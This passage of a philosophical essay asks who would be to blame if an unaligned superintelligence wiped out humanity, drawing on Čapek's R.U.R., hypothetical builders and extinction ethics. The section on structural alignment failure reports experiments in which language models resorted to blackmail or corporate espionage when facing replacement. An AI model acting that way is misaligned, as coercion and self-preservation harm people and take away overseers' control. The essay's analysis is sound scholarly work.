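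By this calculation, a year's subscription would cause nearly three times as many deaths as one American's lifetime emissions do on Bressler's estimate, which is very hard to believe. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet whoever emits it, without anyone else having to decide anything. Money from a subscription leads to a superintelligence only if executives decide to spend it on building one, and they would probably make the same decision without this customer. Averaging therefore works reasonably well for climate change but poorly for AI, where much more depends on what a few people decide.

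If enough customers preferred companies that let outsiders inspect their work, allowing inspections would be profitable. But each customer has only a small duty, and someone who needs an AI system for her job may have no good alternative. An investor who provides a billion dollars can ask to see the safety plan first, and is harder for the company to replace than a customer. If he invests knowing that the company has no plan for controlling what it is building, he helps to impose the risk, so he may deserve some blame as well.

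Voters face the problem that Sinnott-Armstrong raised about driving. He thought that citizens should press their governments to act, but one letter to a politician is about as unlikely to change the climate as skipping one Sunday drive. The answer is to organise, as a group of law students in the Pacific did when they started the campaign for the climate opinion in 2019. The government of Vanuatu took it up, and in 2023 the United Nations General Assembly agreed to ask the court for the opinion. None of the students could have obtained it alone. Most campaigns achieve far less, but this one shows how people with little power can gain more by forming a group.

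Schwenkenbecher thinks each member of such a group has a duty to contribute until the goal is reached or there is good reason to think that too few others will help. This could let everyone refuse on the grounds that the others are refusing. She replies that people must first make a reasonable effort to persuade one another. The philosopher Robert Goodin noticed that even willing people can get stuck if each says only "I will if you will". He proposed that each should also promise to act if the other has made that first promise. If two governments made both promises about slowing down AI, and could inspect each other's compliance, both would be committed to slowing down.

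Governments have more power over AI than any other outsiders, because they can inspect companies, license dangerous work and negotiate with one another. The climate opinion does not cover AI, but the same reasoning would support a duty on states that host the leading companies to prevent serious harm to people abroad. This matters because most of the world's population cannot vote in those states. An accident at a Californian laboratory could kill people in Kenya, and all Kenyans can do about that risk is ask their own government to complain.

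### What "humanity's fault" can mean

Calling an unaligned superintelligence "humanity's fault" is most useful as shorthand for the failure of particular organised groups: the companies that built the system and the governments that could have stopped them but did not. These groups can make decisions, receive warnings and change course, so they can be to blame for failing to do so. If the phrase means that every human being would deserve blame, it is false. If it means only that the disaster would come from people and not from nature, it is true but does not identify who is to blame.

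Many other people have a forward-looking duty to help prevent the disaster, and its size depends on what they know and can do. A legislator on a technology committee has a large duty, and someone with a vote and a little spare time has a small one. Persson and Hedlund point out that people who neglect such a duty can be to blame afterwards. A legislator who left the warnings unread would bear considerable blame. The voter might be slightly to blame if she knew of the danger and ignored an easy chance to help, but not if no candidate offered to do anything about it. A farmer who had never heard of superintelligence would not be to blame, though he would die in the disaster too.

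## Imagined builders: from Čapek's robot factory to the careful team that fails

If a superintelligence killed a farmer who had never heard of it, someone else might be to blame. Real cases make it hard to say who, because carelessness, competition and bad luck usually occur together, but fiction can separate them. The Czech writer Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which opened in Prague on 25 January 1921 and introduced the word "robot", portrays the people who build the robots that destroy humanity. Čapek gave nearly all of these builders a different excuse.

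### The makers explain themselves

Čapek's robots are artificial workers made of living matter rather than metal. A company on a remote island makes them by the million and sells them worldwide, and governments turn some into soldiers. Eventually the robots set out to exterminate humanity. They surround the director's house, and the people who run the company spend their last hour arguing about whose fault it is.

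Hallemeier, who is in charge of training the robots, says that nobody is to blame, because the robots changed. In an older English version, which Standard Ebooks reproduces, he says that nobody is to blame except the robots. Depending on the translation, he anticipates either the responsibility gap or the idea that a machine can deserve blame.

Harry Domin, the director, regrets nothing. He says he wanted to free people from degrading work and never cared about the shareholders' dividends. This is a defense against a charge of greed, but not of recklessness. Six months earlier he had noticed signs of trouble and ordered a gunboat as a precaution, but he kept the factory running. When he wrongly believes the revolt has failed, he plans to open a factory in every country and train each factory's robots to hate those from every other factory, so that they can never unite again.

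Busman, who keeps the accounts, thinks the company made too many robots, and admits that he and his colleagues did all they could to hasten the disaster. But he adds that the number of robots a company makes depends on demand, not management. Many businesses could say this with some justification, since a rival would have filled any orders they refused, but Busman's company owned the only robot factory in the world and kept both copies of the formula. After Helena, Domin's wife, burns them, nobody can make another robot.

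Dr Gall, the head of research, confesses that he secretly made a few hundred robots more irritable, knowing what might happen. Busman objects that Gall altered only one robot in a million, so his experiment hardly matters. But one rebellious robot can stir up the rest, just as one sick traveller can start an epidemic. Gall doesn't answer Busman, but he never takes back his confession.

Gall had acted at Helena's request. She was afraid that the robots would come to hate people, and hoped that making the robots more human would make them hate people less. Her kind motive lessens her blame. But neither she nor Gall told the others, who might have objected in time that nobody hates people as much as other people do. Domin makes this objection only when it is too late.

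Only Alquist, the head of construction, says that they should all accept the blame, himself included. He is more honest than the others but spreads the blame too evenly, since a man who put up buildings did much less to cause the disaster than a director who saw the signs and carried on. Alquist's own failing was to keep working for Domin, though he had felt uneasy for years and had been praying for God to destroy Domin's work.

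### Rubin's charge against moral machines

In his 2011 essay for The New Atlantis, Charles Rubin described this scene as a flight from responsibility. He argued that Domin's grand vision and Busman's market both let a man claim that things could not have gone otherwise. He also thought the others had talked Gall out of his guilt with bad reasoning, and pointed out that one of the robots Gall altered starts the rebellion.

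Rubin thought that people who want to build moral machines were repeating Domin's mistake. He included Yudkowsky among them, as well as Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who wrote *Moral Machines* (2008). Domin takes it upon himself to remake human life so that nobody else has to be responsible for anything. Rubin argued that people likewise want machines to act responsibly only because they expect to give the machines their own responsibilities.

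He supported this charge with a dilemma. A machine that learns morality from its programmers will be about as confused as they are, which is not good enough for something so powerful. But a machine morally better than people will sometimes do things that look wrong to them, and they will not know whether it has malfunctioned or understood something they missed. They will be tempted to trust it, and the more they depend on it, the less they will decide for themselves. In the play, people who no longer need to work also stop having children, so humanity would have died out even without a revolt.

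Yudkowsky's 2001 design was partly meant to leave decisions with people. His AI would do what a person asked as long as it hurt nobody else, and would not try to settle what makes a life good. Rubin thought this achieved less than it seemed to, because the machine would still have to balance everyone's conflicting requests. He is right about that, but courts also settle conflicts between people, and living under a court does not make people irresponsible.

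The Friendly AI side also has a simpler answer, which is that making a machine safe does not transfer responsibility to it. A carmaker that fits good brakes is still responsible for them. Similarly, builders who deliberately chose an AI's goals would be more clearly responsible for what it did than builders who gave its goals no thought. If powerful machines are going to be built anyway, leaving them without morals will not make anyone more responsible.

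Rubin's worry applies better to the people who use such machines. An official who overrules a computer and is wrong will take the blame himself. If he follows the computer, he can blame it, so he may follow it even when he has doubts. The remedy is to hold him responsible for the decision in both cases. This problem matters even for ordinary software, and it is a poor reason to build a superintelligence without trying to make it moral.

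Gall and Helena attempted something like Friendly AI when they changed the robots' character. Rubin thought it telling that Helena believed people could manufacture a soul. But she and Gall worked in secret on an untested theory, and the company sold the results. A Friendly AI researcher could say that this shows how badly people can do the work, not that they shouldn't do it.

### Four builders of the same machine

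Čapek's characters differ from one another in too many ways. We can instead imagine four builders, Anna, Ben, Clara and Daniel, who each complete a superintelligence that kills everyone.

| Builder | Known precautions | Could anyone have aligned it? | What the builder wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Skipped one | Yes | People to flourish |
| Ben | Took them all | Yes, but nobody yet knew how | People to flourish |
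| Clara | Took them all | No | People to flourish |
| Daniel | Took those that served his own aim | Yes | Machines to replace people |

### Anna, who skipped a test

Anna's engineers have a six-week test that shows whether an AI behaves differently when it thinks nobody is watching. A rival is about to release its own system, so Anna cancels the test.

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand gave a rule for deciding whether somebody has been negligent. A person should take a precaution if its burden is smaller than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Suppose Anna's test had only one chance in a thousand of preventing the disaster:

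1/1,000 × 8 billion people = 8 million expected lives

Her best defence is that delay also causes deaths. If her superintelligence would have saved 30 million people a year, a six-week delay would have led to about 3.5 million deaths. The test was worth more than twice that many lives. In any case, Anna was thinking about her rival, not the sick. She was reckless if she knew what the test was for, and culpably ignorant if she didn't know because she had told her engineers to stop bothering her with such things.

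But if the test would have missed the flaw, everybody would have died anyway, and we cannot say that cancelling it killed them. She is no less to blame for cancelling it, like the laboratory director whose careless staff happened to carry only dead virus. She must still answer for building the machine, as Ben must.

### Ben, who took every known precaution

Yudkowsky once thought he had nearly been a builder of this kind, though a less careful one. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he describes looking back in late 2002 at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realising what they would have done. He had never written the program, and he decided it would be vain to say he had almost destroyed the world. But he also thought it too easy to say he had never come close, since he had fully intended to build the AI.

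He does not claim to have taken every precaution. He had argued carefully for going ahead at full speed, and had given reasons for tolerating the risk of a fundamental mistake, but the possibility of failure had never seemed real to him. He concluded that "Nature was allowed to kill me", meaning that people could follow the rules of science, mean well and run the best project in the world, and still die of their error. He had been comparing himself with rival researchers, but what mattered was whether his design would work.

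*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* therefore proposes a much stricter rule than taking every known precaution. Yudkowsky resolved not to proceed until he knew positively that it was safe. One commenter, apparently Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, replied that this was risky in practice, because somebody who tried to solve the safety problem without a concrete design would probably miss important things, and would take so long that others would build a powerful AI first. Another commenter answered that getting there faster was pointless unless the plan led to a good outcome.

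Legg's objection has some force, because engineers usually learn about safety by building things. If Yudkowsky's rule required certainty, nobody could introduce a new drug under it. But a drug company can give its product to a few volunteers and stop if they fall ill. Ben can learn from weaker systems, but if his superintelligence is the first one able to defeat every human attempt to stop it, he cannot try it on a few people first. So his rule should be stricter than the drug company's.

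Yudkowsky also writes that only the action matters, not the reasons for it. That is true of whether people survive, but how much the builders are to blame depends a great deal on their reasons. Suppose Ben had a theory of alignment whose predictions about weaker systems had been correct for ten years, and he had paid hostile outsiders to look for mistakes and given them the power to stop him. They found none, because nobody in the world yet understood the mistake he had made. If the benefits also justified a risk he had good reason to believe was small, Ben might deserve little or no blame, even though everyone died.

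Now suppose that Ben took every known precaution but knew that there were few of them and that nobody could say whether they were enough. Although he worked carefully, he was reckless to go ahead, like a surgeon who scrubs his hands thoroughly before an operation that no patient has ever survived. Evan Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, which suggests that a company that built one now would be more like the surgeon than like the Ben with a tested theory.

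### Clara, who attempted the impossible

Clara is as careful as Ben, but no method could have aligned her superintelligence, however long she had waited. In her defence, she can appeal to the principle that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do, which also limits people's duties over climate change. Philosophers often associate this principle with Immanuel Kant and sum it up as "ought implies can". A man who cannot swim has no duty to dive in after a drowning child, although he should shout for help.

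1. Clara had a duty to align her superintelligence only if she could.
2. She could not.
3. So she had no duty to align it, and did no wrong by failing to.

This is a good argument, but it shows only that Clara was not at fault for failing to align the superintelligence. If a man who cannot fly a plane takes off with passengers on board, he is at fault for taking off, even if he is not at fault for failing to land. Clara had a duty either to align the superintelligence or not to build it, and she could have met that duty by not building it.

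Some philosophers reject the principle. They say a man who has gambled away his rent still ought to pay his landlord, even though he no longer can. Others answer that he has lost that duty but is to blame for the gambling. The disagreement makes little difference in Clara's case, because on both accounts she is at fault for what she did while she still had a choice.

How much blame she deserves depends on her evidence. If she had read and understood a sound proof that alignment was impossible, and knew that an unaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, her conduct was closer to murder than to recklessness. If competent researchers disagreed about whether alignment was possible, she was reckless. If everybody had excellent reasons to think it was possible, she was no more to blame than Ben with his tested theory.

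Even if alignment were impossible, disaster would not be certain. *AI Survival Stories*, by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, describes four ways in which humanity might survive. Scientific barriers or a worldwide ban might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. If extremely powerful AI did appear, its goals might be harmless, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. The paper compares these safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, because each can fail but humanity survives if any one of them holds.

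Suppose each safeguard has an even chance of failing, and the failures are independent. These figures are invented. The risk of disaster would be:

½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/16, or about 6%

If alignment is impossible, that safeguard is certain to fail and the risk doubles to 1/8. Once Clara finishes her machine, scientific barriers and a ban have failed too. The only safeguard left is the ability to detect and disable the machine, so the risk is now 50%. That safeguard may be much weaker than this figure assumes, since Hawthorne and his co-authors argue that an arbitrarily powerful AI would require arbitrarily reliable safety mechanisms.

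They also argue that no single participant can stop the race. "Ought implies can" may therefore excuse Clara for not stopping everyone else from building a superintelligence, but it does not excuse her for building one herself.

### Whether alignment failure is "structural"

A real builder might hope to use Clara's defence, which a recent paper appears to support. In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue that such failure is "structural, not accidental". They begin with experiments in which language models resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage when their goals conflicted or they faced replacement. In their view, these models had learned from human writing how people behave, rather than going wrong in some new way.

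They rely on the anthropologist Alan Fiske's theory that people deal with one another in four basic ways: by sharing, by obeying authority, by taking equal turns and by trading at a price. Blackmail coerces people as authority does and sets a price as a market does. They argue that it differs only in degree from an ultimatum in a trade negotiation or a contract that a monopoly imposes on its customers. A model that learns about ordinary bargaining therefore also learns about blackmail. Training can make blackmail less likely, but it does not remove what the model has learned, so the behavior may return under pressure.

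Sornette and colleagues also argue that humanity has no single set of values for an AI to follow. They cite the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved that when people rank three or more options, no method of combining their rankings into one can always satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions.

These arguments do not show that alignment is impossible in the sense Clara needs. Sornette and his colleagues acknowledge that preventing harmful behaviour is not impossible in principle, only fragile and dependent on circumstances. That fragility is a reason for more care. Arrow's theorem is also less discouraging than it sounds, because one of its conditions is that if everybody prefers one option to another, the combined ranking must keep that order. People disagree about taxes and religion, but nearly all of them would rather not have a machine kill them. An AI could respect that preference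 without resolving their other disagreements.

Someone can still be to blame for a structural failure. If a building collapses because of its structure, people ask who designed it. A structural danger is also easier to foresee than an accident, so a builder who accepted this theory would have less excuse for being surprised.

The theory does spread the blame more widely. Sornette and his colleagues think the greatest danger is that AI will speed up existing human conflicts faster than governments can manage them. They recommend limits on the speed of deployment, legal liability and ways to slow or pause the use of AI when the whole system is at risk. Yet they call it naive to think that technological progress can simply be halted. Humanity as a whole may be unable to halt it, but a company that used this to explain its own decisions would be making much the same argument as Busman.

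### Daniel, who wanted people replaced

Daniel thinks machines would be better than people and wants them to take over. His superintelligence does exactly what he intended, but it is still unaligned because its goals conflict with what nearly everybody else wants.

Under some definitions of "humanity", Daniel could deny that it had died out. Nick Bostrom has used the word to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count even non-biological descendants as human if their moral status is at least comparable to ours. Daniel's machines might qualify, but they would still have killed eight billion people, and calling the machines human would not make that any better for the victims.

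Nearly everyone who writes about human extinction agrees that it would be bad at least to the extent that people suffered or died early. On equivalence views, nothing else about it would be bad. On further-loss views, the absence of future people, or of art, science and moral life, would also be a loss. Derek Parfit held that the difference between killing 99% of people and killing everyone is much greater than the difference between killing 99% and peace. Pro-extinctionists think a world without people would be better, usually because of human suffering or the damage people do to nature.

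These views differ most over a gentler version of Daniel's plan, in which his AI uses honest arguments to persuade everybody not to have children, and the last people die of old age.

| View | The AI kills everyone | The AI persuades everyone to have no children |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Very bad | Not bad in itself |
| Further-loss | Even worse, because of the lost future | Still very bad |
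| Pro-extinctionist | The killing is very bad, but the world afterwards is better | An improvement |

Even if the world is better without people, Daniel may have done wrong by killing them, because how good or bad an outcome is doesn't by itself settle whether anyone did wrong. An avalanche may be as bad as a massacre, but it does no wrong. And if a surgeon killed a healthy man to save five patients with his organs, four more people would be alive, yet most of us would think the surgeon had done something terrible.

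Most pro-extinctionists would not support him. David Benatar, a philosopher who thinks it would be better if humanity came to an end, accepts extinction through natural deaths without new births, but not through killing. There are exceptions, such as the Gaia Liberation Front, which has urged its sympathisers to wipe people out with engineered diseases.

Daniel's best chance of a moral defence is total utilitarianism, the theory that people should maximise the total amount of wellbeing. If his machines were numerous and much happier than people, and he could not have created them without the killing, a strict total utilitarian would have to say that he acted rightly. Most people would take that as evidence against the theory. Daniel would also be relying on his opinion that machines can be happy at all, and if he was wrong, he killed eight billion people without creating any happiness in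 return.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism gives a more believable answer. Roughly, it holds that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People can reasonably reject a principle that lets a stranger kill them to make room for something he prefers. But as Elizabeth Finneron-Burns has argued, extinction that did not harm the interests of anyone alive against their will need not be wrong on this theory. The gentler Daniel might therefore do no wrong, provided that his AI persuaded people without manipulating them. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick would have disagreed, since he called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

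Unlike the other builders, the Daniel who kills people does so intentionally. He may be perfectly sincere, and the regress argument that would excuse sincere lead manufacturers might excuse him too, which seems a better reason to doubt the argument than to forgive him.

In *R.U.R.*, Alquist, the last man alive, sees two robots fall in love and greets them as a new Adam and Eve. Rubin doubts that people without Alquist's faith will find the future so bright. But even if Alquist is right about the robots, he has not changed his mind about their makers, and he can welcome the robots without thinking that the people who made them did humanity a favour.

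### Whether blame makes sense if nobody survives

Busman remarks that people usually look for somebody to blame because it consoles them. Alquist could still be consoled this way, because the robots spare him for working with his hands as they do. If a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody could demand an explanation from Anna, punish her, forgive her or learn from her mistake.

But whether someone deserves blame depends on what he did, not on whether anyone is left to blame him. Suppose the last two people on Earth live on an island, and one poisons the other to get his food, then chokes to death that evening. Nobody will ever accuse him, but it is hard to believe that the murder stopped being wrong when he died.

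Günther Anders, a German philosopher who wrote about nuclear war, feared that after human extinction it would be as if nobody had ever lived, because nobody would remember. That would be a real loss, but it would not change what had happened. An archaeologist who finds a Stone Age skeleton with an arrowhead in its back may have discovered a murder whose victim had been wronged all along, even though everyone had forgotten it for thousands of years.

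People can blame Anna beforehand for the risk she is taking, and can tell her that the deaths will be her fault if they come. This answers a possible objection, that blame is a kind of message and it is empty to say she deserves it for killing everyone, since beforehand she has not done it and afterwards nobody is left to send or receive it. A passenger may say the same to a drunk driver. He hears her while he can still stop, and her words are not empty even if the car then crashes and kills them both.
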